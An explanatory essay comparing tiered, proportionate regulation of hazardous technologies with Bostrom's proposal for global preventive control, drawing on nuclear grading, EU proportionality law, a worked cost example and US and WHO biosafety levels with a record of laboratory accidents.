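# Tiered and proportional governance of hazardous technologies as an alternative to global preventive control

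## What are graded rules and global preventive control?

Some technologies can do harm on almost any scale. A microbe can infect one laboratory worker or start a pandemic, and the nuclear chain reaction used in power stations can also destroy a city. Governments mostly regulate such hazards through *tiered regimes*, which sort activities into classes by danger and impose stricter duties on the more dangerous classes, so that the heaviest duties fall on the few uses that could kill on a large scale. Such rules may not cope with the worst technologies that people may yet invent. This concern has led to a more drastic proposal, *global preventive control*, which means universal surveillance able to stop dangerous acts in advance, a global authority able to bind every state, or both.

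### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the standard case for global preventive control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Many earlier authors had touched on the idea, but the scientist Michael Nielsen wrote in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that he knew of no earlier in-depth analysis.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest various shades of gray, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck, and a ball can't be put back once drawn. His main example is "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines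 that a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Physicists would have rediscovered the method however firmly a government suppressed it, the materials were already in every town, and some people would have used the bombs out of hatred, for extortion, or to see what would happen.

The hypothesis itself is that, if technological development goes on, "a set of capabilities will at some point be attained" that would make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely". The exception is a civilization that "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition is Bostrom's description of the present world order, and it has three features:

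1. Limited capacity for preventive policing. No state can watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to commit an illegal act, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
2. Limited capacity for global governance. The world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems or protect global commons, least of all where states see vital security interests at stake.
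3. Diverse motivations. Many actors pursue money, power or comfort, and a few would act to destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the *apocalyptic residual*.

Bostrom also defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. That death toll is more than double the combined share of the population killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu, and world output fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression. He deliberately sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when the harm would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic controls. He presumes that even people who distrust surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

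Easy nukes are an example of what he calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual suffices to bring devastation about. Ease and size trade off against each other here. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, the world might get by. If the same five people and the same year produced a pathogen that could kill billions from a single release, it probably would not. The other types depend less on malice:

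- In Type-2a ("safe first strike"), a few powerful actors, usually states, have strong incentives to use a devastating weapon, for instance because whoever strikes first comes through fairly unscathed.
- In Type-2b ("worse global warming"), a great many ordinary actors each gain from a slightly damaging act, and the damage adds up to devastation.
- Type-0 is the hidden accident, such as a physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet. Bostrom's evidence that experts can miss such things is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, for which American scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons and got 15.

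### Four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world

Bostrom considers four things that could in principle stabilize a vulnerable world: restricting technological development, changing the mix of human motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He thinks the first two hold only limited promise.

Halting technological development would require ending nearly all invention everywhere, and he regards permanent stagnation as itself an existential catastrophe. But he supports narrower restraint. He would discourage research into laser isotope separation, which could make it easier to enrich uranium for weapons, and he wants protective technologies to arrive before the destructive ones they guard against. These measures would mostly delay the danger, and they would not solve the problem if protection always remained much harder than destruction.

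Changing people's motives does little against a Type-1 vulnerability, because in the worst cases one person with the means and the wish is enough. Bostrom reckons that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many culprits a future technology would need in order to devastate civilization, so he spreads his uncertainty evenly over several orders of magnitude. Suppose, for example, that the number needed could be anything from a thousandth of the residual to all of it, with each factor of ten equally likely. Halving the residual then averts only the cases in which the number needed is between half of the residual and all of it. Those cases cover log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, of one factor of ten, which is a tenth of the whole range. If the range were six factors of ten, they would be a twentieth. Bostrom has more hope for Type-2a, where a more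 peaceable attitude in a handful of states could matter a great deal, and less for Type-2b, where he suspects that a private gain of under 1 per cent of annual income would tempt half of humanity into the damaging act.

The remaining options are policing and governance. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred from causing mass destruction, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. If each of them could destroy a city, punishing them afterwards would be useless. The state would have to stop anyone who began preparing an attack, and its chances of doing so would depend on how long preparation takes, how visible it is, and whether officers could distinguish it from innocent behaviour.

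Domestic policing does not help when the danger comes from states themselves, as when one could safely strike first. It also fails if one country declines to take part, since a pathogen able to kill billions could come from there. Bostrom therefore adds a global authority that could, for instance, order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and then send in inspectors. For the purposes of the hypothesis alone, a single dominant superpower would be enough. He concludes that policing and global governance together would stabilize most vulnerabilities.

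### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive surveillance might look like. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where a guard could watch any inmate at any moment. In Bostrom's version, everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI software classifies the wearer's hand movements, nearby objects and situation in real time. If the software flags something suspicious, the feed goes to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer over an audio link or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places that have adequate sensors. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs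 them. Both software and human overseers watch the officers for abuse.

Bostrom chose the Orwellian names deliberately, as a reminder of how people could use such a system. But he means the cost estimate seriously. He calculates that continuously monitoring everyone in the world would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

Bostrom argues that it could be too late to start building the system once a black ball appears. Reliable surveillance would take many years to build, but there might be only hours or days of warning if somebody posted a simple recipe for mass destruction online. He is also discouraged by the record of international cooperation, since decades of open nuclear danger produced only limited disarmament. He therefore raises the possibility of building the system early and leaving most of it switched off, though he admits that this creates a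 risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". He says almost nothing about the costs and errors of universal surveillance.

### What Bostrom grants to targeted measures

Bostrom also reviews more modest countermeasures and finds some more useful than others. Censoring dangerous information is at best a stopgap, because others will rediscover what one group hides. Deterrence makes good sense but would not stop the apocalyptic residual, even if the police caught every perpetrator. Extra caution by one developer helps little if less careful ones follow. He is most favorable to restricting access to materials, instruments and infrastructure, which he calls "a great way to mitigate some kinds of (gray-ball) threats". This stops working when too much of the economy needs the ingredients, or when they are already widely available, as glass and batteries are.

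For biology, he suggests that laboratories could run background checks on staff who handle dangerous work, governments could require licences for amateur biohacking, and a few closely monitored firms could sell DNA synthesis as a service, so that customers would not own the machines. Each measure relies on a *chokepoint*, a scarce input, facility or supplier that the dangerous activity depends on. Such measures may matter most early on, when a new technique often requires specialist skill and equipment, and careful screening of a small group of scientists could noticeably reduce the risk.

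Bostrom even suggests that a practical effort should start with partial solutions of this sort, though he warns that they cover only some scenarios and may not last. The American experience partly supports this warning. Since the anthrax letters of 2001, the United States has put more weight on vetting people who work with dangerous pathogens. But a bad actor can look for a country with laxer rules, and the vetting focuses on samples of microbes, while information and technique are increasingly the greater worry.

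He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, although he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of arguments for and against more surveillance and stronger global governance. He claims only that the hypothesis is a reason to favour them, that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability, and that other considerations could outweigh it.

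Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously but calls the remedy extreme and suspects that there are other ways out, though he does not say which. He also describes a "friendly world", in which such catastrophic capabilities are extremely unlikely to turn up, and treats it and the vulnerable world as ends of a continuum. If he is right about that, the amount of control that technology needs is a matter of degree, which is the assumption behind tiered regimes.

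### Tiered regimes and their four tools

In nuclear safety, tiering is known as the "graded approach". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommends that regulators adapt the rigour of their oversight to how likely something is to go wrong at a facility and how severe the consequences would be. A research reactor and a large power station then follow the same principles but face different amounts of inspection and paperwork. One reason for grading is that regulators have limited staff and need to send them where the danger is. According to the IAEA's *Application of a Graded Approach in Regulating Nuclear Installations* (2021), member states still had difficulty grading in a systematic and documented way, and most of the agency's peer reviews of national regulators had led to recommendations or suggestions on the subject.

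Tiered regimes draw on four main tools, all of them familiar from ordinary life.

**Containment levels** are graded sets of physical barriers and working practices. A hospital puts a patient with a broken leg in an open ward and a patient with infectious tuberculosis in a closed room with controlled air.

**Licensing** forbids an activity until an authority has approved it. A company may not sell a new medicine until regulators have accepted its evidence. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) explains that prior approval of drugs, pesticides and food additives reverses the burden of proof, because the law treats these products as hazardous until their producers show otherwise.

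**Thresholds** are stated levels at which stricter duties begin, such as the acceptable daily intake of a food additive. Scientists set this intake using a safety factor that depends on how uncertain the data are, and they set no acceptable intake for substances they recognise as carcinogenic or damaging to genes.

**Liability** makes whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards, and the amount owed rises with the damage. A driver who cripples a pedestrian owes far more than one who dents a car. Bostrom himself relies on holding people accountable afterwards in his global-warming scenario, where emissions build up slowly and it does not matter much if a few polluters escape.

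Much of this overlaps with Bostrom's list of partial solutions. A tiered regime differs from the Panopticon mainly in whom it controls. It places duties on people who take up a dangerous activity, which they do by getting a licence or entering a laboratory. The Panopticon covers everybody, because in Bostrom's hardest cases anybody could take up the activity at home.

### Two meanings of proportionality

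People defend tiered regimes as "proportionate", a word with two meanings that are easy to run together.

In the first sense, the strictness of control should match the expected harm, which is probability times loss. The IAEA's advice uses this sense, as does radiation protection, where ICRPaedia's *Graded approach* describes protection proportionate to the "magnitude and likelihood of the risk". In an invented example, a workshop has a one-in-ten chance each year of an accident that kills one person, and a laboratory has a one-in-a-million chance each year of a release that kills ten million. The expected toll is 0.1 deaths a year at the workshop and 10 at the laboratory, so the laboratory should have much stricter rules even though the release will almost certainly never happen. The calculation depends heavily on a tiny probability that nobody can observe directly, which is a serious weakness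 when harm has a *fat tail*, meaning that rare extreme events account for much or most of the expected total.

The second meaning is a legal test for choosing between measures. In *Fedesa*, the Court of Justice of the European Communities (1990) held that a ban on an economic activity is lawful only if it is appropriate and necessary for a legitimate objective. Where several appropriate measures exist, the authorities must take the least onerous, and its disadvantages must not be disproportionate to the aims. If a locked freezer and a stock register secure a pathogen as well as constant filming of the staff would, the filming fails the test, however deadly the pathogen is. According to *Proportionality in EU Law* (2017), courts normally hold member states to the least restrictive means but usually strike down acts of the EU itself only if they are manifestly disproportionate.

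The European Commission applied the legal test of proportionality to uncertain hazards. In its communication, it defines proportionality as fitting measures to the "chosen level of protection" and calls the choice of an acceptable risk eminently political. It says that measures should not aim at zero risk, and that regulators should consider milder alternatives that give equivalent protection, such as tighter controls or reduced exposure. Regulators must also consider harms that will appear only ten or twenty years later. The Commission still accepts that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response.

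The legal test would not automatically rule out the Panopticon either. Bostrom's argument fits the test rather well, because he holds that milder measures are inadequate against a weapon that anybody can make from household materials, and a court compares burdens only among measures that work. A defender of tiered rules can answer that some less intrusive measure is adequate for the hazards that actually exist, but must show this for each hazard. The last part of the test is whether the disadvantages of universal surveillance would be out of proportion to the protection it gives, and Bostrom declines to give a verdict on that.

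## Why would graded harm call for graded rules?

The case for tiered regimes is that the best level of control differs from one technology to another, because technologies vary widely in the harm they can do and control is a burden. Control takes money and staff, delays useful work and limits what people may do, and these burdens usually grow as it gets stricter. If regulators applied the same rules to everything, they would either impose heavy burdens to prevent small harms or leave the worst dangers almost untouched.

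The range of harm is hard to measure for technologies that do not exist yet. Bostrom imagines an invention that lets an average person kill at least a million people. He treats it as roughly equally likely that such a person could kill one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. He has no data behind these odds, but on his assumptions, even among inventions this destructive, the worst could kill about 8,000 times as many people as the mildest.

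Controls that slow research in general can be expensive. The economist Matt Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, estimated that the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to somebody who earns $50,000 a year. He then weighed these benefits against the danger that better biology will help terrorists make new viruses. In his model, faster science remains worthwhile if the new dangers kill fewer than roughly 0.15 per cent of people a year and cannot end civilization, and the best forecasts he found were well below that rate. The result becomes unclear only when the model includes the end of civilization. Clancy compared faster with slower science and did not study regulation, but his result fits the case for tiers, because it implies that holding back all of science does more harm than good unless the danger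 is of the most extreme kind.

### Ease and destructiveness

A technology's danger depends at least on how easily people can misuse it and how much damage each misuse does. Bostrom compares a small bomb ("moderately easy nukes") with a pathogen ("moderately easy bio-doom"), keeping ease of misuse the same and varying only destructiveness. The bombs would make a well-resourced terrorist group such as Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, much more dangerous. He expects that with the pathogen, civilization would probably fall within a few years.

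Bostrom also varies how easy it is to cause harm. In his "very easy nukes" scenario, anybody could make a portable thermonuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon. One person would still struggle to bomb hundreds of cities before the police caught them, but hundreds of people would probably each destroy one city. He therefore counts a technology among the worst if it makes moderate harm extremely easy or extreme harm moderately easy. A regime that ranked technologies only by the size of a single event would underrate the kitchen-sink bomb, while one that ranked them only by how many people could use them would underrate a pathogen that fewer people could make but that could cause extreme harm.

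Rules also work less well when a technology is easy to use. Officials can inspect a dozen large laboratories but not every kitchen, so enforcement costs more and prevents less as the number of possible users grows.

### A worked example

In an invented example, technology A has a 10 per cent chance each year of an accident that costs $1 billion, B has a 1 per cent chance of one that costs $100 billion, and C has a 0.1 per cent chance of one that costs $10 trillion. The expected loss is $100 million a year for A, $1 billion for B and $10 billion for C, so C is the most dangerous even though its accident is the least likely.

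Regulators can choose among three measures for each technology. Light rules cost $20 million a year and remove 50 per cent of the expected loss, licensing costs $300 million and removes 90 per cent, and strict control costs $600 million and removes 99 per cent. The yearly total to minimise is:

total = cost of control + (1 − share of loss removed) × chance of accident × size of loss

Licensing B, for example, costs $300 million and leaves a tenth of the $1 billion expected loss, which makes $400 million.

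| Control cost plus remaining loss, $ million a year | A | B | C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 11,100 |
| Light rules | 70 | 520 | 5,020 | 5,610 |
| Licensing | 310 | 400 | 1,300 | 2,010 |
| Strict control | 601 | 610 | 700 | 1,911 |
| Rules matched to hazard (A light, B licensed, C strict) | 70 | 400 | 700 | 1,170 |

Matching the rules to the hazards costs $1.17 billion a year, compared with $1.91 billion for strict control of all three and $5.61 billion for light rules on all three. Most of the saving over strict control comes from A, where regulators would otherwise spend $600 million a year to prevent $99 million of losses.

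The same arithmetic sets the boundaries between tiers, since a stricter measure is worth adopting once the extra loss it prevents exceeds its extra cost. Moving from light rules to licensing costs another $280 million and removes another 40 per cent of the expected loss, so it is worthwhile when that loss exceeds $700 million a year (280 ÷ 0.4). Light rules are better than no rules above $40 million, and strict control is better than licensing above about $3.3 billion.

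The example also gives some support to uniform strictness. If regulators had to pick one measure for all three technologies, they should pick strict control, because too little control of C costs far more than too much control of A and B. Tiers lower the total cost only if strict control is expensive. If it cost $60 million a year instead of $600 million, it would be the cheapest choice for every technology, and there would be no reason to have tiers.

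### How strict could the top tier be?

The argument from graded harm does not settle how strict the highest tier should be. Regulators could accept it and still put a worldwide ban, or even Bostrom's Panopticon, in that tier. The argument only counts against applying such measures to every technology.

At his own estimate of $140 per person, the Panopticon would cost about $1.1 trillion a year for eight billion people. If strict control already removed 99 per cent of a technology's expected loss, the Panopticon could remove only the remaining 1 per cent, even if it prevented every disaster. That would be worth the money only if the technology's expected loss were above about $110 trillion a year, which is close to everything the world produces.

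But strict control can remove 99 per cent of the expected loss only when there is something to control, such as a laboratory or a scarce material. If people could make the weapon at home, the same rules might remove only half. The Panopticon would then pay for itself if the expected loss were about $2.2 trillion a year, for instance from a 1 per cent annual chance of losing two years of world output. These sums put a price on lives and leave out the loss of liberty and the risk of totalitarian rule, so they make the Panopticon look better than it is. Even so, whether it is worthwhile depends at least as much on the effectiveness of targeted rules as on the size of the possible harm.

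### Can regulators sort technologies in advance?

To match rules to hazards, regulators need to know roughly how dangerous a technology is, preferably before anyone builds it. Past accidents are a poor guide to rare disasters. Even with no controls on C, there would be a 95 per cent chance of no accident in fifty years.

In the plain version of Bostrom's urn, the colour of each ball is a complete surprise, so nobody could sort the balls beforehand. Bostrom admits that his own advice, to slow down dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, doesn't really make sense on that version. He therefore gives the balls textures that correlate with their colours, so that inventors get clues before they draw. He also connects some of the balls with elastic bands, so that pulling one out drags others with it.

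Such clues can mislead even well-informed people. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the US armed forces at the end of the Second World War, declared as "an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry at the US naval academy. Nielsen argues that the bomb was implausible to anyone who did not understand some very recent physics.

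Forecasters disagree widely about the worst cases. Clancy draws on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 170 people debated long-run dangers. Half were subject experts and half were "superforecasters" with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median expert saw a 10.25 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within some five-year period by 2100, and the median superforecaster saw a 4 per cent chance. Clancy's estimates of the annual extinction risk were 140 times as high when based on the experts' answers as when based on the superforecasters'. In the worked example, a technology goes from needing no rules to needing strict control when its expected loss grows about 83-fold, so two groups that differed by a factor of 140 could put the same technology at opposite ends of the scale.

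The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, proposes mapping the space of possible technologies to improve foresight. He finds it odd that Bostrom treats invention as nearly random and then relies on surveillance and policing once the danger appears. Ćirković wants researchers to identify dangerous technologies (the "black balls" in Bostrom's urn of possible inventions) in advance and leave them uninvented. They would chart a "tech tree", a diagram of which inventions depend on which, and mark the risks on each branch. They would use existing forecasting methods such as patent analysis, expert surveys and simulation, and combine the results with a scoring system. Ćirković offers this as an addition to Bostrom's policies and does not claim to refute his hypothesis.

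Ćirković answers the worry that technology is too complex to map by comparing it to a broken car. The owner doesn't know which of tens of thousands of parts has failed. A good mechanic can't describe every part either, but knows roughly what each group of parts does and which tend to fail. A similar picture of technology should be possible because engineers develop it step by step, usually from neighbouring technologies. He adds that confident claims of impossibility have often been wrong. The philosopher Auguste Comte thought nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of, and Orville Wright thought no aeroplane would fly from New York to Paris. Ćirković concedes that such cases do not prove the map is possible, but he puts the burden of proof on the sceptic.

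The comparison with a mechanic is doubtful, however. Mechanics know which parts fail because many cars have already broken down, but we have no record of civilizations destroyed by their own inventions. A tiered regime could work with a much cruder map than Ćirković has in mind, since it only has to sort technologies into a few broad classes. But publishing even a crude map might help the people regulators fear. Nielsen recounts that the weapons designer Ted Taylor said in an interview that there was a way to make a crude atomic bomb so simple that he did not want to describe it. The physicist Peter Zimmerman read this and worked out the design himself.

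### Can regulators separate useful techniques from harmful ones?

Regulators might know exactly which uses of a technology are dangerous and still be unable to restrict them without restricting the useful ones. The mathematician John von Neumann thought this was usually the case in *Can we survive technology?* (1955). He had been appointed to the US Atomic Energy Commission before he wrote the essay.

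Von Neumann argued that technologies and their underlying sciences are so intertwined that, in the long run, holding back any one part would require stopping all technological progress. He thought useful and harmful techniques were too close together for anyone to "separate the lions from the lambs". As evidence, he cited military secrecy, where governments had worked hard to keep classified science apart from open science but had succeeded for perhaps five years at a time. He guessed that a division between useful and harmful subjects would also break down within a decade. A division made for safety would have to last, even if a few years' lead is enough for a military secret.

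He thought competition made things worse, because harmful techniques have military uses that reward whoever breaks a ban. A ban would therefore have to be enforced worldwide. Only an extremely powerful and reliable authority could do that, and if one existed, the world would already have solved its international problems.

Much of this is a stronger objection to banning technologies than to grading them. Tiered regimes usually attach duties to materials, quantities, buildings and uses, which officials can often separate even when the knowledge is common. For example, a person who knows the design of Taylor's bomb still needs about a dozen kilograms of plutonium oxide. Nobody knows an easy way to make it, and governments control its distribution. Nielsen mentions leaded gasoline and asbestos, which governments can ban without banning the basic research behind them.

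Bans of that kind can work despite some cheating, though. If a few builders go on using asbestos, the ban still prevents most of the harm, but a single violation of a ban on a pathogen that kills billions could cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. For most of his life Nielsen believed that science needs only local limits on obviously harmful applications, but the vulnerable world hypothesis has made him doubt that this principle should hold forever.

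Clancy questions whether von Neumann's reasoning still applies. Von Neumann seems to allow that separation can work for several years, and Clancy thinks that time could be quite valuable if AI is about to transform society, since AI might also produce defences against engineered viruses. The point about competition is harder to answer. A country that tightens its rules on a militarily useful technique gives an advantage to countries that do not, so national tiers may be least reliable at the top of the scale, where failure would do the most harm.

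Von Neumann preferred to abolish war as an instrument of national policy and did not recommend a world authority. For the remaining problems, he put his hope in patience, flexibility and intelligence. He also warned that most first guesses about the effects of new technology are wrong, and his own essay contains examples. He expected people to be intervening in the climate on a vast scale within a few decades and thought energy might become as free as air.

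### What happens to the lower tiers?

A tiered regime also has to deal with the many activities it ranks as minor. Regulators in many fields already practice risk-based regulation, which concentrates their effort on the most serious risks to their objectives. According to Baldwin and Black (2016), this approach has been central to British regulatory policy since the 2005 Hampton review of inspection and enforcement, and many other OECD countries have adopted it.

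In an earlier paper, *When risk-based regulation aims low*, Black and Baldwin (2012) point out that "low risk" in practice means "low priority". They call sorting risks into classes "an art rather than a science", and describe how office politics can distort it. Departments may exaggerate their risks to attract money. A regulator may label only as many risks "high" as it has the resources to handle, or may move firms into higher classes if those firms pay higher fees. The environmental regulators they studied could not agree on whether coal-fired power stations were low risk.

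Small risks can also add up. Effluent from one farm may do a river little damage, but effluent from thousands of farms can ruin it, and a regulator who scores each farm separately may never notice. In the worked example, a hundred sites, each with an expected loss of $10 million a year, would all fall below the $40 million at which light rules become worth their cost. Together they would carry an expected loss of $1 billion a year, as much as B.

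Black and Baldwin also distinguish activities that are harmless in themselves from activities that are safe only because somebody manages them well. Managers can become complacent, and regulators may inspect less often because nothing has gone wrong. The distinction matters most for extreme hazards. Under strict control, C still has an expected loss of $100 million a year, the same as A with no rules. A regulator who ranked technologies by remaining risk would treat A and C as equally risky, and might then relax the controls that had made C look safe.

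In Black and Baldwin's survey of environmental regulators in the United Kingdom and Ireland, most agencies used the same tools for low risks as for high ones, but less often or less intensively. Some research they cite suggests that inspecting firms less often makes little or no difference to how well they comply. Respondents mostly thought their agencies were good at noticing when a risk had changed, though many said this was very difficult and often happened only after a complaint. Neighbours who would complain about a smell are unlikely to know about a badly kept virus collection. Black and Baldwin also warn that satisfied staff may not be thinking critically, and senior policy officials were less satisfied than field officers.

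The second part of *When risk-based regulation aims low* proposes a grid that sorts sites by the nature of the risk and of the firm that runs them, and suggests how closely to supervise each. For the most dangerous technologies, regulators would do better to base the tier on what could happen if the controls failed, and to let a good safety record affect only how often they inspect.

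## How do biosafety levels work, and how often do laboratories fail?

Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes have worked under graded rules for decades, so they offer some of the best evidence on how a tiered regime performs. In the United States, the rules centre on four *biosafety levels*, set out in the manual *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (BMBL). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) publish the manual, which first appeared in 1984 and is now in its sixth edition.

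### How a laboratory arrives at a level

Scientists first sort microbes into four *risk groups*, mainly by how sick a microbe makes people, how readily it spreads and whether doctors can prevent or treat the disease. Group 1 microbes don't normally make healthy adults ill. Group 2 microbes, such as *Salmonella*, cause disease that is rarely serious and usually treatable. Group 3 microbes, such as the tuberculosis bacterium, can kill, but treatment often exists or the disease spreads slowly. Group 4 microbes, such as Ebola virus, are deadly and usually have no dependable treatment.

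Staff next assess the risks of the planned experiment. They consider how much of the microbe they will grow, whether any step throws droplets into the air, whether the work needs needles or animals, and how experienced the workers are. They then choose one of the four biosafety levels (BSL-1 to BSL-4). Each level adds to the requirements of the one below it.

| Level | Typical agents | Added practices | Added equipment | Added building features |
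|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* | Hand washing, no eating, no pipetting by mouth | Lab coats and gloves; work on an open bench | A sink and doors |
| BSL-2 | *Salmonella*, *Staphylococcus aureus* | Training with pathogens, restricted access, warning signs | Ventilated safety cabinets for steps that splash or make aerosols | Self-closing doors, a steam steriliser nearby |
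| BSL-3 | Tuberculosis bacterium, the SARS virus | Strict control of entry, decontamination of all waste, medical monitoring | All open work with the microbe inside cabinets; respirators where needed | Two sets of doors, air that flows inward, surfaces that staff can seal and disinfect |
| BSL-4 | Ebola and Marburg viruses | Change of clothes on entry, shower on exit | Gas-tight cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply | A separate building or isolated zone with its own filtered air and treated drains |

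At BSL-1 and BSL-2, safety depends mostly on what workers do. BSL-3 adds a building that should keep the microbe in if a worker makes a mistake, and BSL-4 puts a complete barrier between the worker and the microbe. Work with infected animals has its own set of four levels.

In the United States, the scientist who leads a project usually proposes its biosafety level. At institutions with NIH funding, a local biosafety committee reviews experiments with genetically modified material. The committee may not lower containment for these experiments without NIH's approval (NIH, 2026), so federal officials check reductions in containment more closely than the original choice of level.

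The institution that wants to do an experiment also classifies it, so a mistake at this stage can defeat the whole system. *Misclassification* means placing a hazard in a tier too low for its danger. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists a case at the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 2005–6, where researchers treated work with Ebola as BSL-2. Sometimes the assessment is sound but the sample contains something else. In 2004, researchers in Oakland, California, injected 50 mice with anthrax bacteria that they believed heat had killed. The bacteria were alive, and 49 of the mice quickly died, though none of the researchers fell ill. At Boston University, three workers caught tularemia, a serious bacterial disease, from what they believed was a harmless strain.

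### The same virus at several levels

The biosafety level depends on the work being done as well as the microbe, as the virus that causes COVID-19 shows. People test themselves for it at home. Hospital staff who run a PCR test, which detects the virus's genetic material, ordinarily work at BSL-2, partly because the chemicals that extract this material also destroy the virus. Researchers who grow the virus in cells work at BSL-3, because a flask of culture can hold far more live virus than a swab, and a spill can put it into the air. If they infect animals, they need the animal version of BSL-3, because animals breathe out virus, bite and scratch.

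The World Health Organization (WHO) used the same example to explain why it changed its own system. Earlier editions of its manual sorted both microbes and laboratories into four classes, and many readers concluded that a group 3 microbe always needs a level 3 laboratory. WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, 4th edition* (2020) tells laboratories to balance safety measures against the actual risk, case by case. Because WHO counts both the probability and the severity of harm, this is close to proportionality in the first of the two senses described earlier. Every laboratory meets core requirements, adds "heightened control measures" if the assessment shows that the core is not enough, and uses maximum containment for the most dangerous work.

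The main benefit of the flexible approach is lower cost. WHO argues that it makes better use of limited resources than tying each risk group to a biosafety level. A small clinic that only needs to diagnose a disease may be able to do so safely without a specialised building it could not afford to maintain.

But fixed levels are easier to enforce. An inspector can see whether a room has two sets of doors, but has to understand the experiment to judge a local risk assessment. The people who wrote that assessment also usually want the experiment to go ahead. The WHO's approach therefore works best where staff are skilled and candid, which is hard to check from outside.

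American officials are also reconsidering the older system. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) invited opinions on whether risk groups are still a useful starting point, particularly when scientists modify a microbe. A modified virus may no longer behave like the natural one that was classified.

### What is law and what is a condition of funding

The American biosafety manual is guidance, and no general federal law requires every laboratory to follow it. A company that takes no federal money can work with many ordinary pathogens without federal approval of its containment, although workplace-safety law and some state or local rules still apply.

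The pressure on universities to follow biosafety rules comes mainly through grants. NIH requires the institutions it funds to follow its guidelines, which currently cover work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material and so leave out much research on unmodified pathogens. Reporting rules are stricter at higher biosafety levels. Institutions must tell NIH immediately about a clear exposure at BSL-2 and about even a potential exposure at BSL-3 or BSL-4. They have thirty days to report other significant accidents and violations.

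NIH's draft replacement for these guidelines would apply to more research and relax the requirements for the lower tiers. It would cover unmodified human pathogens, and experiments NIH doesn't fund if the institution receives any NIH money. One or a few committee members could approve certain low-risk work on the committee's behalf. Institutions would need NIH's approval to reduce containment only for microbes in risk groups 3 and 4, and only the first time. They would have to post their incident reports on a public website, including minor ones that they would no longer have to send to NIH. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026.

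Binding law applies to *select agents*, microbes and toxins that the federal government lists as severe potential threats to people, animals or crops. Anyone who holds one must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, run by the CDC and the Department of Agriculture, even if the work receives no public money. Holding one without registration is a crime. Registered laboratories must keep inventories, accept inspections and report any theft, loss or release, and the FBI checks everyone who has access. The strictest rules cover Tier 1 agents, which have the greatest potential for deliberate mass harm and include Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium. Laboratories must protect these agents with extra physical barriers, assess whether each worker is suitable before granting access, and keep watching for warning signs afterwards.

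The select agent tiers mainly address theft and misuse, while biosafety levels mainly address accidents, so the two rankings can differ. Laboratories do some work with anthrax at BSL-2 because the disease hardly ever passes from person to person, but anthrax is in Tier 1 because somebody could use it as a weapon.

### The accident record

Manheim and Lewis compiled 71 events between 1975 and 2016 in which people released, mishandled or came into contact with pathogens that could serve as weapons or need similar safeguards. They searched academic papers, government reports and the press, and included both accidents and deliberate use. They left out infections that health workers caught from patients, along with many laboratory infections that posed little danger to anyone else. Some events are minor, such as a missing mouse or a rule violation that exposed nobody.

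Most of the events affected only a few people. Four accidents in research or defensive laboratories killed one person each. But more than 100 people died in 1979 when a Soviet weapons plant at Sverdlovsk released anthrax, after a misunderstanding about a filter that workers had removed for cleaning. The Soviet programme was illegal under the Biological Weapons Convention, and biosafety levels can do little about a laboratory that a state is hiding.

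An accident in Birmingham, England, in 1978 killed Janet Parker, the last person known to have died of smallpox. She was a medical photographer who worked on the floor above a smallpox laboratory and seems never to have entered it. Nobody has established how the virus reached her. Her death shows that containment has to protect people who never agreed to take part in the research, and that investigators cannot always find out which barrier failed.

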